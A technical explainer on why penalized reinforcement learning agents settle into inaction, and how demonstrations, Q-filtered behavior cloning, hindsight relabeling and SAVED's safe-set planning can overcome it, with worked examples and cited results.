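# Using demonstrations and hindsight relabeling to overcome inaction caused by safety penalties and sparse rewards

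## Why a penalized learner may settle for doing nothing

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. At each step the agent observes a state, such as a robot's position and its distance from the nearest obstacles, and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, called the reward. A policy is a rule that assigns an action, or probabilities of actions, to each state. Training adjusts the policy to maximize the total reward. Safe reinforcement learning deals with tasks in which some actions do damage, so the agent has to reach its goal without, for example, hitting anyone, falling over or dropping what it holds.

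If early attempts bring many penalties and almost no rewards, training can produce a policy that hardly acts, even though a safe way of completing the task exists. This problem is penalty-driven inaction. One group of remedies gives the agent demonstrations (recordings of a human, a controller or another policy performing the task) or other recorded data. Another group relabels failed attempts as successes at goals the agent happened to reach. How much either can help depends on why the agent favors inaction, which a short calculation can show.

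### Reward, cost and the multiplier

Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard definitions. The return of a policy π is the expected sum of its rewards, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1:

J_R(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

The Q-value Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. Many algorithms learn Q-values and pick the action with the highest one. In the simplest version, each update moves Q(s, a) toward r + γ·max Q(s′, a′), where s′ is the next state and the maximum is over the actions available there. This is called off-policy learning because the update needs only a recorded transition (state, action, reward, next state), which can come from any policy. An off-policy learner stores past transitions in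 a replay buffer and trains on samples from it.

Behavior cloning uses supervised learning to train a policy to predict the demonstrator's action in each state, without rewards. Offline data are a fixed set of recorded trajectories, good or bad, that a learner trains on without any new interaction with its environment.

A reward is sparse if the agent receives it only on completing the task, or if it stays constant at every step until then. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (2026) gives a typical example, in which a simulated unicycle robot earns a reward only at the end of the run and only if it has reached the target. Everything else earns zero, which can make learning slow or even unstable.

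The simplest way to make a learner account for safety is to subtract a penalty from the reward. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that this falls short because a violation may be rare but catastrophic, may be unacceptable even during training, and may be impossible to capture with a smooth penalty. The standard model therefore records unsafe behavior at each step as a separate number, the cost. In a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), the goal is to find the policy with the highest return among those whose expected total cost J_C(π) is at most a limit d.

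To solve a CMDP, many algorithms turn the limit back into a penalty, but one whose weight adjusts itself. They look for a policy that maximizes J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d), where the weight λ ≥ 0 is the Lagrange multiplier. Gorbov, Latyshev and Panov (2026), in *Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, use the usual update rule, with C as the current estimate of the cost:

λ ← max(0, λ + C − d)

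λ rises while the cost exceeds the limit, which increases the penalty on every unsafe step, and falls once the cost drops below the limit. Some implementations also cap λ, as *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does for a task with a collision limit of zero. When the limit is zero, C − d is never negative because costs are never negative. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) point out in *SB-TRPO* that λ can then only increase. If it overshoots early in training, it cannot come back down.

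### What an attempt is worth

Suppose that completing the task earns R, that an attempt succeeds with probability p, and that it collects an expected penalty k along the way. Leaving discounting aside, the attempt is worth pR − k. Standing still earns nothing and costs nothing. With R = 1:

| Policy | Success rate p | Expected penalty k | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random exploration | 0.001 | 0.2 | −0.199 |
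| Standing still | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Competent policy | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.90 |

Acting is better than doing nothing only if the probability of success, p, exceeds k/R, the ratio of the penalty to the reward for success. At the penalty level of random exploration, the agent would have to succeed in more than 20 percent of its attempts, two hundred times as often as it does. The threshold would fall to 5 percent at the competent policy's penalty level, so the agent needs the higher success rate while it is still exploring randomly and is least able to reach it.

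A penalized learner can get stuck doing nothing before it becomes skilled enough to benefit from acting. Suppose a policy has two parameters, the probability q of attempting the task and a skill level s that runs from 0 (random exploration) to 1 (competence). If the success rate and penalty change linearly with s between the values in the table, the policy's value is q × (−0.199 + 1.099s). Attempting the task therefore has negative expected value when s is below about 0.18, where the success rate reaches 17 percent. An agent below that skill level that never attempts the task (q = 0) is at a local optimum, because attempting slightly more often lowers its value and extra skill has no effect if it is never used. This agent's policy has a value of 0, while the best policy in the family has a value of 0.90.

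Inaction is a local optimum, but it is not inevitable. A learner that starts at q = 1 and knows the exact slope in every direction would climb to competence in this example, since skill raises the value faster than abstaining does. Real learners have to estimate the slope from samples, and the sparse reward makes this difficult. In a hundred random attempts, the chance of not seeing a single success is about 90 percent. In that case, the agent has seen only a hundred attempts with an average value of −0.2. It has good evidence about the penalty and none about the reward, so it makes fewer attempts and collects less of the data that could correct its estimate. Adding a few random actions afterwards does not help much, because they only sample random exploration again, which really is worse than standing still.

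A Lagrange multiplier can raise the required success rate further. Suppose a random attempt has a cost of 0.2, the limit d is 0.05 and the multiplier starts at 1. Each update during random exploration adds 0.15 to the multiplier. After ten updates it is 2.5, the penalty per attempt is 0.5, and the required success rate has risen from 20 to 50 percent. If the agent then stops acting, its cost is 0 and the multiplier falls by 0.05 per update. After fifty updates it reaches zero, and attempts carry no penalty. A positive limit therefore gives the agent a chance to resume exploring, though perhaps a brief one, because a single update on random attempts raises the multiplier from zero to 0.15. With a limit of zero, the multiplier does not fall while the agent is inactive, so the penalty remains.

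Raising R enough to make random exploration break even would leave the penalty with little effect. R would have to be 200, and at that value a reckless policy with a success rate of 0.95 and a penalty of 5 is worth 185, more than a careful one with a success rate of 0.90 and a penalty of 0.05, which is worth just under 180.

The opposite error is to reward safety itself. Hazra and colleagues consider penalty functions that become a bonus when the cost is below the limit, and warn that a bonus that keeps growing can overshadow the task reward. In their example, a robot must reach a rock on the far side of a pond but takes such a cautious path that it never gets there. In the sum, standing still is now worth some b > 0, so an attempt must be worth more than b instead of more than 0. The penalty function Hazra and colleagues propose levels off, which keeps the bonus bounded.

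The calculation changes if the sparse reward is −1 per step until the task is done. In a 100-step episode, standing still now gives a return of −100, and so does a failed attempt before its penalties are subtracted. A successful attempt that takes 40 steps saves 60, so acting has the higher expected return if 60p > k. This is the earlier condition with 60 in place of R. With a penalty of 12 per attempt, the agent must again succeed more than 20 percent of the time for acting to be better, so the negative reward does not by itself make the agent act.

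A per-step penalty creates a different danger if a violation ends the episode. An agent that crashes at step 5 with a penalty of 12 gets −17, far better than the −100 for standing still, so it may learn to crash immediately. *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026) reports a collapse that fits this pattern. The task is to steer the tip of a robot arm around pillars, with a constant penalty for every step and another for collisions. In preliminary runs where a collision ended the episode, the policy trained without the paper's extra safety term reached a collision rate of 100 percent. With the paper's default penalties, 0.05 per step and 0.2 per collision, crashing improves the return if it saves more than four steps. The paper describes the collapse only as a failure to learn, so the early exit is a plausible but unconfirmed cause. In the final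 experiments, the arm could pass through the pillars and was penalized for each step inside.

### Agents that stopped exploring

Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025) give the clearest small demonstration in *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*. They used Island Navigation, a grid world in which the agent must cross an island to a goal cell without stepping into the water. Entering the water brings a negative reward and ends the episode, and the only positive reward is at the goal. To keep the agent from memorizing one route, they built four versions with different starts, goals and shorelines and drew one at random for each episode. The agent was a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimates Q-values from an image of the whole grid.

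The agent explored at first, but soon it was moving back and forth between two or three cells near its start until the episode ended at 100 steps. The grid has no action for staying in place, so this was as close as the agent could get to standing still. Its Q-values were low everywhere, both deep inland and at the water's edge. Mani and colleagues then gave a second DQN one extra input, the distance to the nearest water. This agent learned low values for cells next to the water and high values for cells three steps from it, kept exploring, and reached the best policy.

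A safe route to the goal therefore existed, and the same algorithm could find it. The two agents received different information but the same penalty for drowning, and only one became inactive. So the penalty caused inaction only in combination with a network that could not distinguish dangerous cells from harmless ones and generalized the penalty to the whole island.

Mani and colleagues connect this with primacy bias, the lasting influence of a learner's earliest experiences on what it learns later. Early penalties make the learner overestimate risk, so it stops exploring too soon and its data stay narrow. The usual remedy for primacy bias is to reset the network periodically. When they tried this on the DQN agent, it caused many more failures during training without much improvement in the result. The extra failures make sense, since a reset agent has to fall into the water to learn to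 avoid it.

The same researchers varied the cost limit in a harder task, turning a pen to a given orientation with a simulated hand that has 24 degrees of freedom. Dropping the pen counts as a failure and can happen only once per episode. They trained the hand with constrained policy optimization (CPO), which tries to keep every policy update within the cost limit. As they lowered the limit, the hand dropped the pen less often but also did less with it. At a limit of 0.01, or roughly one drop in a hundred episodes, the agent learned nothing about the task and did not move. They used a limit of 0.1 for their main experiments.

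The hand in the pen task earns more reward the closer the pen comes to the target orientation, so a tight enough constraint can evidently cause inaction even when the reward is not sparse. However, the CPO runs do not show whether any policy can turn the pen while dropping it in fewer than one episode in a hundred, so they provide weaker evidence of penalty-driven inaction than the island does.

Wagner and colleagues prove that the trap exists for CPO with a cost limit of zero. In their example, the agent makes two decisions. Action a in the first state leads to a second state, where the reward is. In the second state, action a incurs a cost and action b is safe. The best policy takes a, then b, for a return of γ and no cost, but CPO does not find it. As long as the policy has any chance of choosing a in the second state, going there more often raises the expected cost, so an update that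 leaves the first decision unchanged always has a lower expected cost than one that makes going there more likely. CPO therefore never raises the probability of reaching the second state above its initial value, when it should instead learn to choose b there. If that initial probability is 0.1, the return never exceeds a tenth of what is possible.

Wagner and colleagues' alternative requires only a fixed fraction of the cost reduction available at each update and leaves the rest of the step for improving reward. They prove that an idealized version reaches the best zero-cost policy in any finite problem that has one, so the failure in the example comes from the update rule. On simulated robots, their method earned more reward but also incurred more cost. In one navigation task, it ended with an average reward of 2.4 and a cost of 18, compared with −1.5 and 9.3 for CPO.

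Overestimating a cost can have the same effect as a cost that is actually high. In *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues (2025) studied a maze with two routes to the goal. The short route has a guard who occasionally appears and causes a very high cost, while the long route has a fixed cost within the limit. They trained an agent that judges each route by its worst outcomes, which should have favored the long route. When the guard was rare enough, the agent took neither route. McCarthy and colleagues attributed this to the agent overestimating the cost of the long route because it had explored that route too little. A variant that explored using optimistic estimates of both reward and cost found the long route.

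The broadest evidence comes from Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy (2025), in *HASARD*, a benchmark of six tasks built on the video game Doom, in which the agent sees only the game's first-person picture. The designers made sure that the agent can always avoid costs, and they kept the rewards fairly dense. In the version with hard constraints, a violation ends the episode or wipes out the agent's progress. They compared PPO, a widely used algorithm that here ignores costs, with a variant that subtracts costs from the reward and a variant with a Lagrange multiplier. These are the average rewards at the end of training on the easiest level:

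| Task | PPO, costs ignored | Costs subtracted | Lagrange multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armament Burden (deliver weapons) | 13.97 | 5.19 | 0.01 |
| Volcanic Venture (collect items near lava) | 15.47 | 0.65 | 1.15 |
| Remedy Rush (collect health items, avoid poison) | 18.09 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Collateral Damage (hit targets, spare bystanders) | 10.12 | 0.47 | 0.15 |
| Precipice Plunge (climb down a cave) | 38.40 | 37.00 | 194.4 |
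| Detonator's Dilemma (explode barrels safely) | 3.73 | 0.67 | 0.03 |

Tomilin and colleagues read the near-zero rewards as excessive caution. Precipice Plunge is the exception. There, the agent with the multiplier learned to walk to the bottom without a single fall. The reward increases with depth, and on this level the cave has a staircase whose steps are too low to cause damage. Even a clumsy agent will sometimes take one step down, and that step is rewarded immediately, so p is high from the start. The agent that only subtracts costs leapt off the edge instead, which still gave a net gain of 27, since a leap earned a reward of 37 and incurred a cost of 10.

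The strength of the penalty matters as the sum predicts. In a separate set of runs without hard constraints, Tomilin and colleagues multiplied the cost by 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 2 before subtracting it from the reward. In Remedy Rush, the reward fell from 95 to 57 to 18 to 0 as the multiplier rose. The cost fell from 50 to almost nothing, so the results would look like success if only safety were measured.

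With a positive cost budget, the cautious phase can pass. Heatmaps of an agent's movements in Remedy Rush show it wandering randomly at first, then collecting greedily at high cost, then restricting its movements, and finally earning high rewards while keeping costs within the budget. The agent's training method can both raise and lower the penalty weight, so this recovery is what we would expect from the falling multiplier in the example.

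### Justified inaction and plain exploration failure

If no safe policy completes the task, doing nothing is correct, and a remedy that gets the agent moving does harm. However, a strict cost limit does not always rule out attempting the task, because a CMDP constrains the average cost. Suppose that every policy that completes the task has an expected cost of at least 0.05 and the limit is 0.01. An agent may still attempt the task in one episode out of five and stay within the limit. Complete inaction is the best policy only if the limit is zero or the designer rejects such averaging.

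An agent may also fail because the reward is so rare that it never finds it. This is an exploration failure, and it would occur even without penalties. Gorbov and colleagues observed both this failure and inaction in one experiment. They trained several algorithms to steer a simulated robot to a goal past hazards, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, 0 otherwise, and a cost limit of 40. CUP scored 1.8 at a cost of 13, and its robot stayed where it was. TD3 with a Lagrange multiplier scored 0.07 at a cost of 65, and its robot moved about, broke the limit and never learned the task. Gorbov and colleagues' own method scored 8.6 at a cost of 33, so the cost limit did not justify inaction. With a dense reward, CUP and TD3 had scored 14 and 16.

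Even here, it is uncertain whether the penalty caused the inaction in CUP. The robot's cost was far below the limit, which should have left room to explore, and the sparse reward may have done as much as the penalty to keep it in place. An agent's behavior alone cannot show which was responsible. The direct test is to retrain the agent without the penalty. If it then solves the task, and a safe solution exists, the penalty caused the inaction.

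A low cost does not show that a learner has solved the task. In a maze task from the same work, in which a four-legged robot has to walk around a wall, three established methods kept their costs below the limit of 25 but never reached the goal. They were safe mainly because the robot did not move. The reward was dense but misleading, since it grew as the straight-line distance to the goal shrank, while the way around the wall leads through places that incur costs.

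Designers can also reward the agent for moving. *Nonholonomic Narrow Dead-End Escape with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains a car-like robot to get out of narrow dead ends, with 500 points for escaping, −100 for a collision and −500 for a crash. If each attempt involved one collision, the robot would have to escape more than 20 percent of the time for its expected reward to be positive. The designers therefore added small bonuses for speed and turning, expressly to discourage freezing, and for motion toward the exit. Such bonuses work only to the extent that designers know in advance which movements to reward.

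Demonstrations and relabeling change other terms of the sum. Demonstrations raise p, the success rate, and good ones also lower k, the penalty. If an agent starts by imitating a mediocre driver, with a success rate of 0.3 and a penalty of 0.1, each attempt is already worth 0.2, so further practice is worthwhile from the start. If there are few recordings, however, the region in which the agent has evidence that it can act safely may shrink to almost nothing, and if the recorded behavior is timid, the agent may learn to be timid too. Relabeling changes what counts as success. When a robot aims for the far side of the room but stops in the middle, relabeling stores the attempt as a success at reaching the middle, so the learner has a reward to learn from after every episode. The relabeled attempt still includes any penalties the robot collected on the way.

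## Adding demonstrations to the replay buffer and the training loss

Recordings of a person doing a task can be added to an off-policy learner's replay buffer. A learner that would succeed by chance once in a thousand attempts then has successes to train on from the first update. *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations* (Nair, McGrew and colleagues, 2017) built a method on this idea that researchers still use as a baseline. Its simulated robot had sparse rewards but no safety penalty, so the results show how well demonstrations solve an exploration problem but not how well they work when there are penalties.

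### How the demonstrations enter training

Nair and colleagues started from deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), an off-policy algorithm for continuous actions such as arm movements. DDPG trains two networks: a critic, which estimates Q(s, a), and an actor, which is the policy and outputs a single action π(s) for each state. Training adjusts the actor's output to increase the critic's estimate. The critic trains toward r + γQ(s′, π(s′)), so its estimate for an action depends on the action the actor would take in the next state.

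The demonstrations go into a second replay buffer, where the learner's own experience cannot displace them. Each update uses 1,024 transitions from the ordinary buffer and 128 from the demonstrations, so one in nine comes from the demonstrator. Both networks train on the whole batch.

The actor also gets a behavior-cloning loss, the squared distance between its action and the demonstrator's, summed over the 128 demonstrated states:

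L_BC = Σ ‖π(sᵢ) − aᵢ‖²

It then follows a combined gradient:

λ₁∇J − λ₂∇L_BC

Here J is the return that the critic predicts for the actor's actions. The weights λ₁ = 0.001 and λ₂ = 1/128 are constants unrelated to the Lagrange multiplier. The J term trains the actor to choose actions with high predicted return, while the other term trains it to imitate the demonstrator.

With this loss alone, the actor could never move far from the demonstrator, even after the critic had found something better. Nair and colleagues therefore added the Q-filter, which applies the loss only where the critic gives the demonstrated action a higher value than the actor's own:

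L_BC = Σ ‖π(sᵢ) − aᵢ‖² · 1[Q(sᵢ, aᵢ) > Q(sᵢ, π(sᵢ))]

The bracket equals 1 if the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. As the actor outperforms the demonstrator in more states, the imitation term becomes zero in those states.

Finally, some training episodes can start in the middle of a demonstration. The program picks a random state from a random demonstration, puts the robot and the objects into that state, and sets the demonstration's final state as the goal. If little of the task remains, the chance of success is much higher than when starting from the beginning. This requires a simulator or some other way of restoring an arbitrary state.

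### Pushing, sliding and stacking

Nair and colleagues recorded 100 demonstrations for each task by steering a simulated robot arm in virtual reality. They compared their full method with DDPG plus relabeling of failed attempts (hindsight goal relabeling), which the full method also includes. In the three basic tasks, the reward was −1 at every step while the object was more than 5 centimeters from its target.

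The recipe learned to push a block to a target in a quarter of the timesteps that relabeling alone needed, and to slide a puck to a target beyond the robot's reach in half the timesteps. In a pick-and-place task with targets in the air, relabeling alone never succeeded. Random movements almost never grasp a block, so the learner had no lifted blocks to relabel. The recipe solved the task in about a million steps, equivalent to six hours on a real robot.

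Only 7 of the 100 sliding demonstrations reached the target. The other 93 were still useful because relabeling changed each one's goal to the place where the puck stopped, which made it a success. A demonstrator who usually misses can therefore still teach sliding, at least if misses do no damage.

Stacking is harder because each block requires another grasp. The bottom block starts in place, so a tower of six takes five placements. With the sparse reward, the robot earns something only while every block is in place. With the step reward, it earns one more point per timestep for each block in place. The table gives the median over runs of the best success rate each run achieved, with dashes for combinations that Nair and colleagues did not report:

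| Blocks and reward | Recipe | Recipe with restarts | Cloning only | Relabeling only | Cloning, then relabeling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, sparse | 99% | 97% | 65% | 0% | 65% |
| 3, sparse | 99% | 89% | 1% | 0% | 1% |
| 4, sparse | 1% | 54% | – | – | – |
| 4, step | 91% | 73% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 5, step | 49% | 50% | – | – | – |
| 6, step | 4% | 32% | – | – | – |

The figures for tall towers are rough because they come from two runs per method for four and five blocks and one run for six.

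The last column shows that cloning a policy and then training it with reinforcement learning was no better than cloning alone. The critic starts untrained, and according to Nair and colleagues, its gradients destroy the cloned actor in the first epoch. Training the critic on replayed data beforehand did not help. The actor therefore has to keep learning from the demonstrations while the critic trains.

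Restarts helped with the hardest towers but hurt with the easier ones. Nair and colleagues point out that restarts bias training toward late states and inflate the Q-values. In a task with penalties, inflated values might counteract excessive caution, or they might cause the agent to underestimate a real danger.

### Pausing to protect the tower

When Nair and colleagues removed the cloning loss but kept the demonstrations in the buffer, the robot took about twice as long to learn to stack three blocks. With four blocks and the step reward, it never succeeded, and instead placed one block on the first and then paused.

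With two blocks in place, the robot earns 1 per timestep. Placing a third raises this to 2, and knocking the second off lowers it to 0. If we ignore the time a placement takes, trying is worthwhile only if the robot is more likely to place the third block than to knock off the second, so a clumsy robot earns more by stopping. Penalty-driven inaction involves the same calculation, except that the robot risks a penalty instead of lost reward.

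Training the critic on demonstrations of complete towers was not enough to keep the robot moving. Adding the cloning loss got it moving again, with 91 percent success on four blocks. With six blocks, stopping early became a problem even with the cloning loss. Nair and colleagues credit restarts with reducing this problem because they regularly expose the learner to higher rewards.

Without relabeling, the robot never stacked three blocks under the sparse reward, even with demonstrations and the cloning loss. Removing the Q-filter slowed learning, though the filter's effect on taller towers was mixed.

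### Other ways to favor the demonstrator

*Leveraging Demonstrations for Deep Reinforcement Learning on Robotics Problems with Sparse Rewards* (Vecerik, Hester et al., 2017) had already introduced DDPGfD, which adds demonstrations to DDPG without a cloning loss. DDPGfD keeps demonstrations and the agent's own experience in one buffer and never deletes the demonstrations. It samples a transition more often if the critic's last prediction for it was far off, and adds a constant bonus to the sampling priority of demonstrations. It also uses n-step returns, which sum the recorded rewards over several steps before adding the critic's estimate, so a reward at the end of a demonstration propagates to earlier states faster.

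DDPGfD learned to insert a flexible clip into a socket from a single demonstration, and it usually completed the insertion tasks in a quarter to half as many steps as the demonstrator. These demonstrations were only about 25 steps long. Nair and colleagues found that adding demonstrations to the buffer was not enough for stacking a tower of four blocks, a task for which they allowed 150 steps. Task length may explain part of the difference.

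For discrete actions, Hester, Vecerik and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations*, proposed a loss on the Q-values themselves. Their algorithm, DQfD, has no separate actor and simply takes the action with the highest Q-value. In each demonstrated state, where the demonstrator chose a_E, the loss is:

J_E = max over a of [Q(s, a) + l(a_E, a)] − Q(s, a_E)

The margin l is 0 for the demonstrator's action and 0.8 for every other action. The loss is zero only when the Q-value of the demonstrator's action is at least 0.8 higher than that of every other action. This keeps the network from giving arbitrarily high values to actions the demonstrator did not take. That could otherwise happen when learning from demonstrations alone, because the recordings contain no data on those actions, and the maximum in the Q-learning update would spread the high values to other states.

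Unlike the Q-filter, the margin loss keeps pushing an action's value below that of the demonstrator's action even if the learner discovers that the action is better. Nair and colleagues object that this can make it impossible to improve on the demonstrator, but DQfD beat the best human demonstration in 14 of 42 Atari games. In Road Runner, it scored about 50,200, compared with 20,200 for the best demonstration. The margin loss leaves some room for improvement because it applies only in demonstrated states, where it competes with the ordinary Q-learning losses.

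*STIR2* (Bujalance and Moutarde, 2022) instead changes the reward, adding a bonus b to each of the last L steps before the goal, both in demonstrations and in the learner's own successful episodes. Since the bonus could change which policy is best, it shrinks as the success rate ζ rises. Ignoring discounting, the average reward per attempt is ζ[R + bL(1 − ζ)], where R is the reward for completing the task. This average keeps rising up to ζ = 1 only if bL ≤ R. With a larger bonus, the learner could earn more by failing occasionally to keep the bonus high.

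Bujalance and Moutarde also tested Nair and colleagues' method on two sets of robot tasks. It was among the weakest methods on one set, where the demonstrations came from a motion planner, and the strongest existing method on the other, where they came from a trained reinforcement learner. Bujalance and Moutarde suspect that a learner can imitate another learner's movements more easily than a planner's.

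### Newer versions of the filter

The Q-filter compares two estimates and ignores how uncertain they are. A tiny difference between two poor estimates is enough to switch imitation fully on or off. Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Based Smooth Policy Regularisation for Reinforcement Learning with Few Demonstrations*, replace the switch with a weight between 0 and 1. They train ten critics and use the spread of their estimates as a measure of uncertainty. One version, SPReD-P, sets the weight to the probability that the demonstrated action is better:

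weight = Φ( (Q̄_demo − Q̄_actor) / √(σ²_demo + σ²_actor) )

Q̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation over the ten critics, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Another version, SPReD-E, makes the weight grow with the size of the advantage and sets it to 0 if the demonstrated action has the lower mean.

Zhu and colleagues compared these with the Q-filter and with RLPD, which fills half of every minibatch with recorded data and has no cloning loss. TD3, a successor to DDPG, served as the baseline without demonstrations. All the methods used hindsight relabeling. These are success rates after one million steps, or ten million for stacking:

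| Task | TD3, no demonstrations | Q-filter | RLPD | SPReD-E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push | 30% | 79% | 97% | 98% |
| Slide | 4% | 7% | 16% | 24% |
| Pick and place | 8% | 61% | 64% | 89% |
| Stack 2 blocks | 1% | 5% | 6% | 92% |
| Stack 3 blocks | 0% | 5% | 8% | 38% |
| Rotate a block in the hand | 7% | 76% | 2% | 83% |

A Q-filter that averaged ten critics had a success rate of only 14 percent on two blocks, so most of the improvement on that task came from the smooth weights. Nair and colleagues reported 99 percent, but they used a different version of the task and reported the best success rate of each run, so the Q-filter's 5 percent does not contradict their result.

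Zhu and colleagues also trained on one expert demonstration mixed with 99 random ones. The Q-filter then did worse than TD3 without demonstrations, while both SPReD versions still learned well. Unlike random movements, even sliding demonstrations that miss the target show someone trying to hit the puck.

Another approach is to sample the recordings selectively. In *Advantage-Aligned Active Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data*, Liu, Le and colleagues (2025) keep RLPD's even split between recorded and new transitions, but within each half they favor actions that the critics rate above the policy's average, using an estimate that is lower when the critics disagree. Among the recorded transitions, they also favor those that resemble what the learner currently does.

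*Expert Behavior Prior Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) keeps the cloning loss but replaces the demonstrator with a generative model, trained on the replay buffer to propose actions with high Q-values. The model proposes ten actions per state, and the actor imitates the one the critic rates highest. The weight on the cloning loss grows when that loss's gradient conflicts with the critic's, and fades over training. On eight standard control tasks, the method scored 26 percent higher than TD3 on average after two million steps. These tasks had no safety penalty, and most were locomotion tasks with dense rewards. The paper leaves safety-critical settings to future work.

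### When the critic prefers inaction

All of these methods except plain behavior cloning rely on a critic, and penalties can distort its estimates. In the earlier example, a competent attempt was worth 0.90, a random one −0.199 and standing still 0. Suppose the critic cannot distinguish the demonstrated route from the learner's clumsy attempts nearby, much as the agent on the island could not distinguish inland cells from the shore. It then learns roughly the average of their values, weighted by how often each appears in training. If one in nine of these transitions is demonstrated, the average is −0.08, which is lower than the value of standing still.

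The average would be positive only if demonstrations made up more than 18 percent of the samples from that region. With RLPD's half share, the average would be 0.35. This is a pessimistic case, because a network with suitable inputs can separate good attempts from bad ones and many of the learner's own samples come from outside that region.

If the actor already stands still and the critic assigns the demonstrated action a lower value than standing still, the Q-filter turns off the cloning loss. The only gradient left in that state comes from the critic, which favors inaction. The filter is meant to protect the learner from bad demonstrations, but here it excludes a good one from the cloning loss because the critic's estimate is wrong.

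The learner can still recover. The last step of a successful demonstration earns the reward directly, so a reasonably accurate critic should value it above standing still, which keeps the cloning loss active for that step. Once the actor copies that step, the step before it also leads to the reward, and imitation can spread backward to the start of the demonstration. But one badly estimated state in the middle can stop this spread. If the actor freezes there, every earlier step leads only to the freeze and is worth no more than freezing immediately. The n-step returns of DDPGfD and DQfD can carry the reward past such a state if the state lies within the n steps.

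There is little direct evidence on how well the full recipe works with penalties. *Safety Augmented Value Estimation from Demonstrations (SAVED)* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2019) tested Nair and colleagues' method with a very large penalty for violations. The method completed no navigation task in its first 100 iterations, although slow learning alone could explain this.

Cloning without a filter, or with DQfD's margin, is more robust to a mistaken critic, because the loss still pushes the learner toward the demonstrator's action when the critic rates that action poorly. However, the learner also keeps copying bad demonstrations. A rising Lagrange multiplier can still outweigh a cloning loss of fixed weight. If the multiplier grows tenfold, so does the penalty's part of the critic's gradient, while the cloning term stays the same.

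The Atari game Pitfall is the closest to a test of the margin loss, because Hester and colleagues describe its positive rewards as very sparse and its negative rewards as dense. Their learner without demonstrations scored 0.0, which is what an agent would get if it avoided every penalty and never found a reward. Pure imitation scored 183. The paper gives three different figures, 51, 57 and 394, for DQfD's best three-million-step stretch. The highest is about a tenth of the worst human demonstration's score of 3,662.

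The demonstrations therefore raised DQfD only slightly above zero. Its reward scaling may have limited the gain, because the algorithm trains on the logarithm of each reward's size. A reward of 4,000 is forty times as large as a penalty of 100, but less than twice as large after scaling. The agent must therefore succeed more often for acting to be worthwhile.

The newer methods would respond differently to a critic that assigns inaction a higher value, though none of their experiments included safety costs. With the earlier value of −0.08, if the estimates from SPReD-P's critics have a standard deviation of 0.1 for each action, the cloning weight is about 0.29, so some imitation continues. If the standard deviation is 0.02, the weight is below 0.01. The estimates may well be this close and still wrong, because all ten critics are trained on the same penalties. SPReD-E gives a weight of 0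 in both cases, like the Q-filter.

Liu and colleagues' sampling could make the problem worse, because it would pick the demonstrated action less often when its value is low, and less often still if the critics' estimates of that value were uncertain. An inactive learner's own data also look nothing like a demonstration of movement. Gao and colleagues' generator has no outside source of successes, so if the critic ranks standing still highest, that becomes the action to imitate.

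Bujalance and Moutarde's bonus affects the critic directly. At its largest permitted value, and when the learner has had no recent successes, it doubles the reward for completing the task. In the earlier example, random attempts would then break even at a 10 percent success rate instead of 20 percent. But the bonus doesn't depend on how the learner reached the goal, so an episode that succeeds after a collision receives the same bonus as one that succeeds without a collision.

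Anyone using a Q-filter with penalties can detect this failure by recording the share of demonstrated states in which the cloning loss still applies. A falling share is fine if the learner's success rate is rising. If the share falls while the learner still never completes the task, the critic is assigning higher values to the learner's actions than to the demonstrated ones before the learner has found anything better.

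## Using demonstrations to mark where exploration is safe

A demonstration that reaches the goal is evidence that the agent can finish the task from every state along the way. The safe set consists of the states from which the agent has evidence that it can finish without violating a constraint. An agent that always keeps a route back to this set can explore around it without needing a penalty to learn where the danger is. Early accidents therefore don't add penalties that make acting look worse than standing still. The agent can still stop moving if the safe set becomes too small.

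### How SAVED plans

Thananjeyan and colleagues built SAVED on this idea. Before the agent takes its first step, SAVED trains three models on the demonstrations. A dynamics model predicts the next state from the current state and action. A value function V(s) estimates how many steps remain until the goal. Both are groups of five neural networks that predict a range of outcomes. A density model represents the safe set. Since the agent will never return to exactly the same state, the density model classifies every state within a distance α of a recorded one as safe.

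At each step, the agent plans H actions ahead. Let s₀ be the current state, s_H the last state of the plan, and n(s) a function that is 0 in the goal and 1 everywhere else. SAVED looks for the actions a₀, a₁, … that

minimize E[ Σ n(sᵢ) + V(s_H) ], with i running from 0 to H − 1,

subject to two conditions:

- s_H lies in the safe set
- P(s₀, …, s_H all satisfy the constraints) ≥ β

The sum is the usual sparse reward of −1 per step with its sign reversed. The second condition is a chance constraint, which limits the probability of a violation instead of ruling violations out.

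To solve this problem approximately, the planner samples many action sequences and simulates each one several times with the dynamics model. It discards a sequence if any simulation ends outside the safe set, or if more than a fraction 1 − β of the simulations violate a constraint. It then samples new sequences similar to the best remaining ones and repeats. The agent carries out only the first action of the best sequence before planning again.

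A plan may leave the safe set as long as it ends inside it. Because the agent replans at every step, it may never take the route back. If it reaches the goal by a new path, all the states on that path join the safe set, and later plans can end there. A failed episode adds nothing to the safe set, but it still trains the dynamics model and the value function.

Standing still at the start satisfies both conditions, since every demonstration begins there. The value function gets the agent moving. Suppose the demonstrations take 70 steps and the planner looks 15 steps ahead. Standing still for those 15 steps gives a predicted total of 15 + 70 = 85 steps, while following the demonstrator gives 15 + 55 = 70. Moving is therefore better, even though the goal is far beyond the planning horizon.

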